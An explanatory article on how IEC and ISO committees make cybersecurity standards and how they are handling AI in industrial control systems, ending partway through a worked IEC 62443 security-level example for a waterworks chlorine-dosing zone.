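# Cybersecurity standards for AI systems and the role of the IEC's technical committees

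## What are cybersecurity standards, and what is the IEC?

A cybersecurity standard is a document that sets out agreed rules for protecting computers, networks and the machines they control against misuse and attack. Some rules cover an organisation's practices, such as who may hold a password and who reads the logs, and others cover products, such as whether a controller checks that a software update comes from its maker. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), founded in 1906 and based in Geneva, publishes IEC 62443, the main series of cybersecurity standards for factories, power stations and waterworks. With the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), it also publishes ISO/IEC 27001, on managing information security in any organisation, and a growing set of standards on artificial intelligence.

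Part 2 of the *ISO/IEC Directives*, the rulebook that the two organisations share, defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use (ISO/IEC, 2021). This is narrower than the everyday meaning, so a company's internal security policy is not a standard in this sense, and neither is a government agency's advice.

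### Why a standard binds nobody by itself

Under Part 2 of the Directives, an IEC standard does not itself oblige anyone to follow it. The obligation has to come from elsewhere, typically a law or a contract that refers to the standard. For example, if a water company's contract for a new control system requires the system to conform to IEC 62443-3-3, the part on system security, the contract binds the supplier to meet that standard. A law can do the same for a whole industry. The European Union's "harmonised" standards fall in between. The law sets the duty, and a company that follows the standard is presumed to have met it.

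The verbs in a standard show which parts are binding. "Shall" marks a requirement, which anyone claiming to conform to the standard must meet. "Should" marks a recommendation, which suggests a suitable course without ruling out others. "May" gives permission. A document that contains only "should" sentences is guidance, and a company can depart from it without violating a requirement.

Requirements also have to be checkable. ISO and IEC ban phrases such as "sufficiently strong" from requirements because they are subjective, and do not let a committee specify a product's reliability unless some test can verify the claim in a reasonably short time. They also prefer requirements on performance to requirements on design, so a standard for tables should state the load a table must bear, not that it must have four wooden legs. These rules are harder to apply to a machine-learning model, because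 "the model shall be sufficiently accurate" is too subjective and a better requirement needs a test that people agree on.

### The IEC, ISO and their joint committee

The members of the IEC are national committees, one for each country. The IEC's profile on the Geneva Internet Platform, a digital-policy information service, lists over 170 countries and more than 20,000 experts, with one vote for each member country. There are fewer than 170 votes because some of these countries are not full members. According to the IEC's *Growing participation*, 77 such countries took part through its Affiliate Country Programme in 2024.

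ISO works in much the same way for most fields outside electrical technology. Information technology fell within both organizations' fields, so in 1987 they set up a joint technical committee, JTC 1. It has subcommittees for information security (SC 27) and AI (SC 42). Each country also has one vote in JTC 1, and a country with separate ISO and IEC members must send a single delegation. The IEC still has its own committees, including Technical Committee 65 (TC 65), which covers industrial automation and is therefore responsible for IEC 62443.

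Experts draft IEC standards, and countries vote on them. A country that takes an active part in a committee is a "P-member" (for participating) and appoints experts to the working group that writes the text. Under Part 1 of the Directives, the procedural rules that ISO/IEC (2026) have just rewritten, these experts act in a personal capacity. If the French committee appoints an engineer, for example, she argues for her own technical judgment, and France may still vote against the resulting text. Observing countries, or "O-members", can comment and attend meetings. Every national member may vote on the two late drafts, whatever its status in the committee.

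### From proposal to publication

Until this autumn ISO, the IEC and JTC 1 each had their own supplement to the common procedures. As ISO (2026) told its committees in May, a single set of rules replaced them on 5 October 2026. An international standard now passes through these stages:

| Stage | Draft | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal (NP) | P-members vote for 12 weeks (8 if the chair shortens it). Two-thirds of those voting must agree, and at least four or five must name experts. |
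| Preparatory | Working draft (WD) | The experts write until the working group reaches consensus. |
| Committee | Committee draft (CD) | Countries send comments for 8 to 16 weeks, and the chair judges whether there is consensus. |
| Enquiry | Enquiry draft (the IEC calls it a CDV, ISO a DIS) | All national members vote for 12 weeks and can still ask for technical changes. |
| Approval | Final draft (FDIS) | All national members vote for six weeks. Technical changes are no longer possible. |
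| Publication | International Standard | The IEC or ISO office corrects errors and publishes. |

Consensus means that no important group concerned maintains its opposition on a substantial point; it does not require unanimity. The committee's leaders decide whether consensus has been reached. They must try in good faith to resolve such opposition, but it is not a veto.

The votes at the enquiry and approval stages follow stricter arithmetic. Two-thirds of the P-members' votes must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. Abstentions do not count, and neither does a "no" that comes without technical comments. Suppose 30 P-members vote and nobody else does, with 21 in favour and 9 against. The draft clears the first hurdle with 70% and fails the second, because 30% of the votes are negative. If ten observers had also voted in favour, the negative share would have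 dropped to 22.5% and the draft would have passed. (An enquiry draft that passes and needs no technical changes skips the approval stage altogether.)

The default ballot and comment periods total 38 weeks, not counting the time needed to draft the text and respond to comments. ISO and IEC allow a project 36 months to reach the approval stage, with a single extension of up to 12 months. The central office automatically cancels a project that misses the deadline. A project that uses the whole allowance takes four years to reach that stage, about as long as ChatGPT has been publicly available.

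A committee that cannot wait for a full standard, or cannot agree on one, can publish a lighter document. A Technical Specification (TS) suits a subject that is still developing or that lacks support for a full standard. It may contain requirements, and it passes in one eight-week ballot if two-thirds of the P-members voting approve it. A Publicly Available Specification (PAS) meets an urgent market need and passes by simple majority. It may also contain requirements, but it lapses after six years at most (four for those from before the October change) unless the committee converts it into another type of document. A Technical Report (TR) also passes by simple majority, but it only informs and may not contain requirements, recommendations or permissions. The type therefore matters when a new IEC document on AI is announced. For example, nobody can conform to ISO/IEC TR 5469, on AI and functional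 safety, because it is a Technical Report.

### Operational technology and the Purdue levels

Most people encounter cybersecurity through information technology (IT), such as email, databases and payment systems. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls a physical process. Engineers usually sort it by the Purdue model, whose levels run from the machinery at the bottom to head office at the top. The table applies the model to a drinking-water works. Its last column gives AI uses from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies from seven countries.

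| Level | What sits there | In the waterworks | Typical AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | Flow meters, chlorine probes, pumps, valves | Source of training data |
| 1 | Local controllers | The small industrial computer that starts a pump when the tank runs low | Light pre-trained models that spot anomalies |
| 2 | Local supervision | The operators' screens for the filter hall | Early warning of equipment faults |
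| 3 | Site-wide supervision | The "historian", a database that logs readings from the whole site | Predicting when equipment needs maintenance |
| 4 and 5 | Enterprise and business networks | Purchasing, billing, head office | Language models and AI agents for business processes |

According to CISA, predictive models mostly work at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data the plant has exported.

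Real plants don't always fit neatly into the levels of the Purdue model. The IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2025), a PAS on connected industrial devices, explains that the model began as a way to classify equipment by function. Security specialists later adopted it for a purpose its designers had not intended. A modern sensor can send its readings straight to a cloud service, skipping every level in between, and one physical computer can host functions from several levels. The levels are still useful for describing what a component does, but they are a poor guide to what it can connect to.

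OT also has different priorities. IT security protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data, and confidentiality tends to come first. *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (Belliardi, 2026), a set of workshop slides by the secretary of TC 65, calls availability the most important of the three for OT. The IEC's profile on the Geneva Internet Platform puts safety first, then integrity, then availability. Both put confidentiality last. If an outsider learns how fast a waterworks pump is turning, little harm follows, but if the controller stops, the town may run out of water. An office can respond to a suspected break-in by locking accounts and switching off a server, but in a waterworks that response could itself interrupt the water supply. Confidentiality still matters, because an attacker with a plant's detailed operating data can plan a more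 precise attack. CISA raises this risk about the central data stores that AI projects tend to create.

### Security and functional safety

IEC documents distinguish between safety and security, though English speakers often use "safe" and "secure" interchangeably. The draft new edition of IEC 62443-1-1 defines security as the condition of an automation system that is free from unauthorised access and from unauthorised or accidental change, destruction or loss. Cybersecurity is the set of actions that prevents problems such as unauthorised use, denial of service, modification and disclosure.

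IEC 61508-0 defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of physical injury or damage to people's health. Functional safety is the part that depends on a system or piece of equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs. For example, it includes a safety valve that opens when a sensor reports high pressure, but not a thick wall around the boiler, which protects people without responding to any input.

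In the waterworks, security fails if someone uses a former contractor's still-active login to change the chlorine dose. Functional safety can fail without an attacker, for example if a gas detector in the chlorine store picks up a leak but the shut-off valve does not respond, and a worker breathes the gas. The draft definition of security also covers accidental change, so a technician who loads the wrong program into a controller by mistake has damaged security. An attacker who disables the gas detector compromises both security and safety, and for this reason the draft of IEC 62443-1-1 does not allow anyone to call an automation system safe unless it is also secure.

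### Programs that people write and models that learn

Definitions of an AI system vary. CISA takes its definition from US law, which describes a system that uses machine and human inputs to make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Read literally, this covers a lot of old equipment, and the agencies do class as AI some conventional control logic that plants have used for decades and that involves no machine learning. The guidance concentrates on machine learning, which is newer, and on language models and agents, which are software that acts with some independence.

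An engineer who programs chlorine dosing by hand writes the rule, such as opening the valve a little further when the probe reads below a certain value. Another engineer can read that rule, work out what it will do at any reading, and correct it if it is wrong. Nobody writes the rule for a trained model. Its developers give an algorithm years of logged readings and doses, and the algorithm adjusts thousands or millions of numbers inside the model until its outputs match the records well enough. An engineer can learn very little about how the model will behave by reading those numbers. If the model doses wrongly on cold mornings, there is no faulty line to fix, and the usual remedy is to collect better data and train it again. The model can also become less accurate without anyone changing it, for example when the waterworks switches from river water to a borehole and the readings no longer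 resemble the training data. Practitioners call this loss of accuracy model drift.

Belliardi describes such components as probabilistic, with outputs that can change even when the inputs stay the same. That is true of most language models, because their engineers usually build in some randomness. It is less true of a small anomaly detector at level 1, which normally gives the same answer to the same reading once its training has stopped. But nobody can confidently predict how the detector will respond to a reading unlike any it trained on.

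Existing standards are hard to apply to AI. According to Belliardi, classical security and functional safety rely on defined roles, a tolerable level of risk, incidents that engineers can reproduce, and remedies that are often patches. With machine learning, risk is hard to quantify, an incident may never recur, and a patch may require retraining the whole model. Agents can also change roles while they run. Belliardi nevertheless holds that AI in manufacturing must meet the existing standards, so engineers have to apply rules written for predictable components to components whose behaviour comes from data.

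## Which IEC committees work on AI and security, and how do they decide?

TC 65 is responsible for the security standards that engineers now have to apply to machine learning, and it would also be responsible for adapting them. According to Belliardi, on 1 March 2026 it had about 510 publications, 95 projects under way and 69 groups. About 1,250 experts from about 37 countries held roughly 2,650 seats in those groups, including liaison seats for other organisations.

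### The groups inside TC 65

TC 65 has four subcommittees. SC 65A covers system aspects, including functional safety, SC 65B covers measuring and control devices, SC 65C covers industrial networks, and SC 65E covers the links between devices and a company's business systems. Security does not belong to any of them. The parent committee keeps it in its own Working Group 10 (WG 10), which has 185 members and is the largest of the 69 groups. These are the groups that bear on AI or security:

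| Group | Members | Task |
|---|---|---|
| WG 10 | 185 | Writes IEC 62443 |
| JWG 21, joint between SC 65A and SC 42 | 64 | Writes requirements for AI and functional safety |
| WG 20 | 57 | Writes a framework for combining safety and security |
| JAG 26 | 34 | Advises on security across all OT |
| WG 31 | 28 | Writes standards on industrial agents |
| ahG 30 | 22 | Studies AI in industrial automation |
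| JAG 25 | 16 | Coordinates with SC 27, the information security subcommittee |

Working groups (WG) and joint working groups (JWG) draft documents. Advisory groups (JAG) and ad hoc groups (ahG) look into a question and report back, and the committee then decides whether to start a project. So 64 people are drafting requirements on AI and functional safety with the AI subcommittee, while TC 65 has a 16-person advisory group on AI security. Belliardi, giving his own opinion and not the IEC's, similarly thinks security standards for AI-heavy manufacturing are more urgent than the safety ones, and further behind.

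The leadership of the ad hoc group on AI also leans towards safety. The group's convenor, Riccardo Mariani, co-leads JWG 21 and the revision of the first two parts of IEC 61508, the functional safety standard. Countries follow each group through a national "mirror committee". According to DIN's *AI in Industrial Automation*, Germany's mirror committee for this group is its committee on general requirements.

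WG 20 has to reconcile two disciplines with separate vocabularies. The IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), a 30-page Technical Report on using IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together, was a first attempt. Seven years later, the group is turning it into a Technical Specification, which can contain requirements. Belliardi calls the work "a challenge by itself".

WG 10 develops IEC 62443 with ISA99, a committee of the International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional association based in the United States. ISA99 does most of the drafting, and the IEC reviews and adopts the text in parallel. This saves the same specialists from writing everything twice. It also lets an engineer who joins ISA99 shape a text well before any country votes on it, although countries can still reject it. Two of WG 10's three convenors come from the United States and the third from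 Canada. ISA published the first standard in this line in 2003 (Cosman, 2021, *ISA IEC 62443 as a Horizontal Standard*).

### How SC 27 and SC 42 divide AI security

JTC 1 writes the general standards on attacks on AI and defenses against them. Within JTC 1, AI security could belong to either SC 27 (information security) or SC 42 (AI), and in practice the two subcommittees divide the work by the kind of question.

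SC 42 describes what an AI system is and how to assess one. It wrote ISO/IEC 22989, on AI concepts and terms, and the list of July 2026 proposals from ISO (2026) includes an SC 42 project on describing an AI system so that an assessor can check it. SC 27 deals with attackers, and wrote ISO/IEC 27090 on security threats specific to AI systems. Its working group on security evaluation is also extending ISO/IEC 15408, the "Common Criteria" that laboratories use to evaluate IT products, to cover AI functions. In March 2026, the group asked its project editors for a first working draft and, for a separate project, asked experts for further attack scenarios against deep learning (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, *WG3 Recommendation*, 2026).

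The committees' responsibilities are harder to separate in a plant than on paper. If the waterworks' dosing model starts adding too much chlorine because someone tampered with the training data, the problem belongs to SC 27. If the model drifted after the works switched to a new water source, it belongs to SC 42. If the overdose could injure people, the safety groups under SC 65A are also involved. The operators see the same wrong number on the screen in every case, and they may need documents from all three committees to decide what to do.

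### What horizontal status obliges other committees to do

To keep its committees from writing competing rules, the IEC can declare a standard "horizontal". ISA explains that such a standard is widely applicable and that all relevant committees are to use it. The Standardization Management Board, which supervises the IEC's technical work, grants the status after an extended review, and gave it to IEC 62443 in November 2021. Electrical Industry's *The International Electrotechnical Commission Designates ISA/IEC 62443 as a Horizontal Standard* (2021) reproduces the wording of the decision, which covers power utilities, water management, healthcare and transport, among others.

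The duty falls on committees, not companies. A committee writing a security standard for lifts, for example, should start from IEC 62443 and add what is specific to lifts, rather than invent its own rules for passwords and logs. Switzerland's mirror committee for TC 65 says in Electrosuisse's *Jahresbericht 2025* that future sector standards will refer to IEC 62443 as their base. Eric Cosman, a co-chair of ISA99, acknowledged in Control Design's *ISA/IEC 62443 designated as a horizontal standard* that the designation "might seem like a procedural detail" but expected it to have significant consequences for the sector committees.

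The IEC's Advisory Committee on Information Security and Data Privacy (ACSEC) serves the many committees that deal with security only occasionally. It prepared IEC Guide 120, whose current edition, *Security aspects* (2023), is a checklist for standards writers. The guide sorts security publications into "basic" ones that apply in any field, "group" ones that apply across a family of related systems, and "product" ones that apply to a single kind of equipment. It also lists matters to consider, such as the supply chain, the handling of newly found vulnerabilities, and whether a site is new or already running, but none of its headings concerns AI.

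Horizontal status would make an AI part of IEC 62443 unusually influential, because every sector committee would be expected to build on it. As long as TC 65 has no such part, the sectors handle AI security on their own.

### Railways, nuclear plants, power grids and medical devices

Railways have gone furthest in treating AI and security together, at least in Britain. BSI, the national standards body, has a single group for railway standards on cybersecurity, AI and machine learning, according to its *Railway Electrotechnical Applications*. The group follows the work on IEC 63452, the international standard on railway cybersecurity, which BSI lists as still in progress. Until it is published, railways can use CLC/TS 50701, a European technical specification from 2023.

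The IEC's nuclear subcommittee, SC 45A, has its own security standard, IEC 62645, and has been considering AI for longer than most committees. In a Technical Report on AI in nuclear facilities, IEC (2023) proposed a structure for a series of nuclear AI standards and recommended a new working group to coordinate them. For power grids, the IEC committee on power system communication maintains IEC 62351, which protects the protocols that substations and control centres use to exchange data. In 2022 ISA99 also set up a group to write a guide for applying IEC 62443 to electricity generation, transmission and distribution. The US Department of Energy and several equipment suppliers took part in the announcement, according to Electrical Industry's *ISA Leading Development of Electric Energy Operational Technology Security Profile* (2022). Of these sectors, medical devices follow IEC 62443 most closely,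 as IEC 81001-5-1, on secure development of health software, adapts the development requirements of IEC 62443-4-1.

Some companies want less of this variety. The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, recently argued for one horizontal standard instead of separate rules for each sector, and proposed IEC 62443. ISA (2026) announced a partnership with the coalition in August. A plant that makes both chemicals and electricity would save effort under a single standard. But ISA sells the IEC 62443 standards and runs certification programmes around them, so it isn't a neutral judge of which standard to choose.

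### Four years for ISO/IEC 27090

ISO/IEC 27090 is the best test so far of whether committees can keep up with AI. SC 27 began the project in 2022. The enquiry draft went out in April 2025 and the final draft in early 2026, and ISO/IEC (2026) published the standard on 14 October. Countries cannot make technical changes to a final draft, so whatever researchers learned about attacks on AI during most of 2026 came too late for the first edition.

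The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) released EN 304 223, a set of baseline security requirements for AI systems, in December 2025, ten months before ISO/IEC 27090 appeared. It contains 13 principles across five phases of a system's life, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026). The standard builds on a British government code of practice and an earlier ETSI specification, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

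One critic of the slower process runs ISO27001security, a website on the ISO/IEC 27000 family of standards. The site's *AI security standard 27090*, written while the standard was at final draft, calls ISO a "sausage machine" and complains about both the delay and the result. The draft concentrated on deliberate attacks, and the critic found too little on design flaws, bugs, power failures, insiders, or harm to people outside the organisation that owns the AI system. The draft also left out the use of AI to defend networks.

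The complaint about scope seems weaker than the complaint about time. ISO/IEC 27090 covers threats specific to AI systems, and SC 42 and the functional safety groups already deal with accidental failure. A standard that tried to cover everything would probably have taken longer still. The critic partly excuses the delay by noting that AI risks and countermeasures change daily, while an ISO standard takes three years or more to prepare and agree. But the delay was not harmless, because an operator who bought a language model in 2024 had to secure it without the international standard.

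The official timetable also leaves out the time before a project starts. For example, a 2023 resolution called for SC 65C, the subcommittee on industrial networks, to form an ad hoc group to prepare a cybersecurity proposal. The decision list from the following year's meeting still had creating the group as a task for the secretariat (IEC, 2024). Belliardi's chart from March 2026 shows an ad hoc group on security for communication, with 22 members.

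New projects are not getting noticeably faster. ISO lets committees choose a timetable of 18, 24 or 36 months. SC 27 chose 36 months for three cybersecurity proposals, on smart cities, edge computing and social engineering, in the July lists and ISO's August list. The subcommittee for audio and video coding, by contrast, chose 18 months for a standard on audio coding for machines.

### The case for a slow process, and the shortcuts

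The main argument for the slow route is that it produces international agreement. The IEC describes its formal decisions as expressing, as nearly as possible, an international consensus, and its national committees undertake to adopt its publications as national standards as far as they can. A waterworks can then put IEC 62443 into a contract with a supplier on another continent, and both sides will know what it requires. Industrial equipment also stays in service for a long time, and a plant that replaces its controllers every 20 years gains little from a standard that changes every six months. That argument is much less convincing for an AI model that its supplier updates monthly.

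TC 65 used the quicker route of a Publicly Available Specification (PAS) for its document on connected industrial devices, IEC PAS 62443-1-6. According to the IEC's project record, the draft ballot opened on 8 November 2024 and closed eight weeks later. The IEC published the document in December 2025, so even this route took 13 months from the start of the ballot to publication, not counting the time spent drafting. Because the document predates the rule change of October 2026, it lapses after four years, at the end of 2029, unless TC 65 turns it into a more permanent document.

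In 2026 SC 65C, a subcommittee of TC 65, approved a "fast track" that skips the committee draft and its round of comments. Proell (2026), in *IEC/IEEE 60802 Status update*, reported the decision from the plenary meetings in Tokyo in June and July. The fast track applies to maintaining documents that originate outside the IEC, for example in an industry consortium. It does not cover IEC 62443, even though ISA99 does most of the drafting. The resolution applies only to SC 65C's working groups, and WG 10, which handles IEC 62443, reports directly to TC 65.

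The IEC also reviews standards after publication. It gives each one a "stability date", until which the text stays as it is, and the committee then confirms, revises or withdraws it. This process keeps some parts of a series much more current than others. The second editions of IEC 62443-2-1 and 2-4, on the duties of plant owners and service providers, are recent, and WG 10 is already working on the third. But IEC TS 62443-1-1, which covers the terminology and basic concepts of industrial security, dates from 2009, before deep learning became common in industry, and its replacement is still a draft.

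### Who takes part, and who can read the result

Committees rarely vote down a proposal in meetings. Proell reports that SC 65C unanimously adopted both resolutions about his project, and the IEC (2024) recorded a series of unanimous decisions by its committee on smart manufacturing. Opposition appears in the ballots on drafts. When countries voted on the enquiry drafts for the third edition of IEC 61508, the United States and the Netherlands rejected Parts 1 and 4, and Denmark also rejected Part 4. Both parts still passed, as the IEC's version of consensus is meant to allow.

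Most countries have too few experts to vote well. Switzerland is rich and has a large automation industry, and its mirror committee sends 29 experts to 20 working groups at the IEC and its European counterpart, CENELEC. In 2025 the committee received 320 documents and had to vote on 154 of them, about three a week. According to Electrosuisse's annual report, it is hardly possible to study all the documents in depth, so the experts concentrate on their own specialities. Smaller countries will do less, and only about 37 countries have any experts in TC 65. Germany has a great many, and by Belliardi's chart, about 30 of the 69 groups have a German convenor, alone or with a colleague. Convenors are supposed to be neutral, but they set agendas, and countries whose companies lend engineers for this work are bound to have more say.

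People without a seat on the committee can still object to a draft standard. Britain's mirror committee for TC 65 puts international drafts through a public comment stage, and BSI's *Measurement and control* invites comments on them. A small water company affected by the standard can also comment, if someone there has time to read the draft.

The finished text is harder to get. The IEC offers free previews but sells the full documents, and a plant that wants all of IEC 62443 has to buy more than a dozen. ISA also forbids entering its standards into AI tools such as ChatGPT, and anyone who does so can lose access. A compliance engineer therefore cannot ask a chatbot what a pasted ISA clause means for a particular pump. The IEC and ISO let their own committees use AI under conditions, which they updated in June, according to ANSI's *ISO and IEC Publish Updated Guidance on the Use of AI* (2026).

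The argument for charging for standards is that somebody has to pay for the secretariats, editing and voting systems. IEC (2026) reported record income for 2025, along with record spending driven by major investments, notably in IT. The argument is reasonable for a voluntary document but weaker when a law relies on the text, because people then have to pay to find out how to comply. The Court of Justice of the European Union took this view of harmonised standards in March 2024, when it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

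### No AI part of IEC 62443 so far

In May 2026 Belliardi listed 11 parts of IEC 62443 in progress, including new editions of the system and component requirements. (His slides number four of them "63441", apparently by mistake.) None has AI in its title. The plenary meetings in Tokyo followed a few weeks later. TC 65 itself put two proposals to a vote that summer, according to ISO's lists of new proposals for July and August. One was on exchanging information between companies in smart manufacturing, and the other was a Technical Specification on use cases for industrial agents, on which voting closed on 23 October. The lists contain no AI part of IEC 62443 and no AI profile.

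A profile, which selects and arranges existing requirements for a particular use, would take less work than a new part. TC 65 already has a specification on how to write one, IEC TS 62443-1-5. The revisions already under way could also cover AI without a separate proposal. Belliardi raised this possibility in May when he asked whether standards in development could "migrate" to cover AI. A new part would take much longer. If a country proposed one now and WG 10 used the full 36 months, the final vote would come around the beginning of 2030.

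## How does IEC 62443 protect an industrial control system?

Any AI profile or AI part that TC 65 writes will have to build on the rest of IEC 62443, which was designed for ordinary plants. The series protects "industrial automation and control systems". *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, a guide from an industry group called the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance (ISAGCA), defines such a system as the people, hardware, software and policies that can affect the safe, secure and reliable operation of a process. A waterworks with excellent firewalls is therefore still badly protected if someone tapes a password to a monitor.

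### Three roles and six parts

IEC 62443 divides the work between asset owners, service providers and product suppliers. In the waterworks, the asset owner is the water company, which runs the plant and stays accountable for its security whatever it buys from others. The service providers are the engineering firm that designs and installs the control system, known as the integrator, and the firm that maintains it. The product suppliers make the controllers, operator screens and network equipment. Six parts of the series contain most of the requirements:

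| Part | Mainly for | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | Asset owner | The security programme, meaning the staff, policies and procedures for running the plant securely |
| 2-4 | Service providers | The skills and practices they must offer, such as screening staff and switching off unneeded functions |
| 3-2 | Asset owner and integrator | Assessing risk and dividing the plant into zones |
| 3-3 | Integrator and suppliers of whole systems | Technical requirements for the control system |
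| 4-1 | Product supplier | How to develop and maintain a secure product |
| 4-2 | Product supplier | Technical requirements for individual components |

One company can hold several roles under IEC 62443. ISAGCA's *Security Lifecycles in the ISA/IEC 62443 Series* (2020) gives the example of an owner that does some of its own maintenance, and suppliers often install the systems they sell. According to Niemann's white paper *IEC 62443 from the planner's and operator's point of view* (Hochschule Hannover, 2025), a water company that plans its own control system needs staff with the skills it would expect of an outside integrator.

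The other parts derive their requirements from Part 2-1. For example, if the owner has to control who can change the chlorine dose, the control system must be able to tell users apart (Part 3-3), and so must the controller inside it (Part 4-2). If the controller can't do this, the owner has to meet the requirement another way.

### Drawing zones and assessing risk

Part 3-2 describes how the owner, usually with the integrator's help, decides how much protection each piece of the plant needs. The IEC sets out seven steps:

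1. Identify the system under consideration, including its boundary and every access point.
2. Make an initial risk assessment.
3. Divide the system into zones and conduits.
4. Compare the initial risk with the risk that the owner is willing to tolerate.
5. If the initial risk is higher, assess each zone and conduit in detail.
6. Document the requirements, assumptions and constraints.
7. Obtain the owner's approval.

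A zone is a group of assets with common security needs. A conduit is a group of communication channels that connect two or more zones and share security requirements. The main purpose of dividing the plant is to limit how far an attacker can get. If everything in the waterworks shares one network, a virus on a billing clerk's laptop can reach the chlorine pump. If the pump is in its own zone, the virus also has to get through the conduit, where a firewall can stop it.

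Part 3-2 requires or recommends separating certain assets from the rest: business computers, safety equipment, devices that connect only temporarily, wireless devices, and devices that connect through outside networks. In the waterworks, the dosing controller, chlorine probe and dosing pump could form one zone, and the gas detector and shut-off valve in the chlorine store another. The operators' screens, the billing system, the wireless level sensors on the reservoir and the maintenance technician's laptop would go in other zones. Separating safety equipment matters because attackers have targeted it, as in 2017, when they used malware called Triton against the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant.

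Zones can also sit inside one another. Niemann describes three boundaries, from the outside in: the factory fence and the company firewall; the production building and a firewall in front of the plant network; and a locked cabinet and encrypted communication between the devices. In this approach, known as defence in depth, an attacker has to cross all three, so a failure at one does not expose the controller.

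The detailed assessment in step 5 has 13 sub-steps, and it is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose the waterworks' team scores likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5 each, multiplies the two, and tolerates a risk of up to 6. (The annex to Part 3-2 offers several example matrices, one of them 5 by 5, but the owner chooses the method.) The team considers an outsider who gets in through the pump supplier's remote connection and raises the chlorine dose:

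- The weakness is a password that several of the supplier's employees share. The team gives the attack a likelihood of 4 and a consequence of 5, because residents could be injured. The risk without any countermeasures is 20.
- The team sets a target security level for the zone, a grade from 1 to 4 that describes how capable an attacker the protection should withstand. It does this before it counts the existing countermeasures, so an old firewall does not lower the target.
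- The team then counts what is already there. The dosing pump has a mechanical limit on its flow that nobody can change over the network, which reduces the consequence to 3. The remaining risk is 12, still twice what the company tolerates.
- Better protection of the remote connection reduces the likelihood to 2. The risk is now 6, which the company accepts.

The team records all this in the cybersecurity requirements specification, along with drawings of the zones and the assumptions it made. The integrator then designs the system from that specification.

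### Security levels 1 to 4

Part 3-3 defines each level by the type of attacker it is meant to stop. The descriptions in the table come from ISAGCA's guide, and the last column adds an example for the waterworks.

| Level | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (casual or coincidental violation) | – | – | – | A technician opens the wrong controller by mistake |
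| 2 | Simple | Low | Generic | Low | A former contractor tries an old password |
| 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate | A criminal group that knows how dosing controllers work |
| 4 | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to control systems | High | A well-funded state team with months to prepare |

Part 3-3 adapts the scale to each kind of protection. For confidentiality, in the wording Niemann reproduces, level 1 prevents eavesdropping and accidental exposure, while level 2 keeps information from someone actively looking for it with simple means.

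The same scale describes three kinds of security level. The target level (SL-T) is the protection the owner wants for a zone. The capability level (SL-C) is what a product or system can provide without extra measures if engineers install and configure it properly. The achieved level (SL-A) is what the running plant provides. A controller that can require a personal login from every user keeps its capability level even if the waterworks switches the feature off, but the achieved level falls.

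Part 3-2 also defines a security level as a "measure of confidence" that a zone is free from vulnerabilities and works as intended. The two definitions don't quite match, because a firewall could have every feature required at level 3 and still contain a programming error that an unskilled attacker could exploit. Engineers check a system against a list of requirements. According to the IEC, the system reaches a level by fulfilling the requirements assigned to that level, directly or through a substitute measure. The committee judged that those requirements will stop the attacker in the table, but reaching the level doesn't prove it.

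### The seven foundational requirements

The requirements fall under seven headings, which the series calls foundational requirements. The IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), better known as Part 3-3, contains 51 system requirements, distributed as follows:

| Foundational requirement | System requirements in Part 3-3 | One control, in the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identification and authentication control | 13 | Each operator logs in with a personal account |
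| 2. Use control | 12 | A laboratory technician can read the chlorine trend but cannot change the dose |
| 3. System integrity | 9 | The controller rejects a dose setting outside the permitted range |
| 4. Data confidentiality | 3 | The system encrypts passwords before sending them across the company network |
| 5. Restricted data flow | 4 | A firewall admits only listed connections to the dosing zone |
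| 6. Timely response to events | 2 | Authorised staff can read a log of failed logins |
| 7. Resource availability | 8 | A technician can restore the controller's program from a backup |

Almost half of the requirements cover who can access the control system and what they may do in it. Only two cover detecting and responding to attacks, although the owner's staff do much of that work under Part 2-1.

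Higher levels add "requirement enhancements" to the basic requirement. For example, at level 1 the system must identify and authenticate people who log in, but a control room crew may share an account. At level 2 every person needs a unique identity. Level 3 adds a second factor, such as a code from a hardware token, for anyone connecting over an untrusted network, and level 4 requires it on every network. Use control works similarly, and at level 4 the system must be able to require approval from two people before an action that could seriously affect the process.

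Under IEC 62443, security measures must not interfere with a plant's "essential functions", which are its safety functions, process control, and the operators' ability to see and operate the equipment. ISAGCA lists three consequences for designers: access control must not prevent essential functions from operating, these functions must continue if the firewall at the zone boundary cuts the zone off, and flooding the network with traffic must not stop a safety function from acting.

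Part 3-3 limits failed logins, for example, but allows exceptions at operator workstations, because an operator who mistypes a password during a chlorine leak must still be able to act. Not every function is essential, though. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Industrial Communication Networks*, India's edition of Part 3-3, gives engineering support as an example of a function that a plant might be able to lose for a while. The waterworks could therefore accept a security measure that sometimes stops engineers from reprogramming the controller, but not one that stops the controller from dosing.

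### The chlorine-dosing zone, worked through

Part 3-3 allows a zone to have a separate level for each of the seven foundational requirements, written in order as a vector, because a plant may need strong protection of one kind and hardly any of another. The IEC gives (2,2,2,0,1,1,0) as an example, where a zero means the zone has no requirement under that heading.

Suppose the waterworks sets this target for its dosing zone:

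SL-T = {3, 3, 3, 1, 2, 2, 3}

The first three numbers are high because someone who logs in, exceeds their permissions or alters the program could change what residents drink. Confidentiality gets only a 1, in line with its low priority in OT. The team gives data flow a 2 because the zone exchanges data with few other systems, and response to events a 2 because staff are on site all day. Availability gets a 3 because untreated water goes out if the pump stops.

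The company likes a controller whose supplier states this capability:

SL-C = {2, 3, 3, 1, 2, 2, 3}

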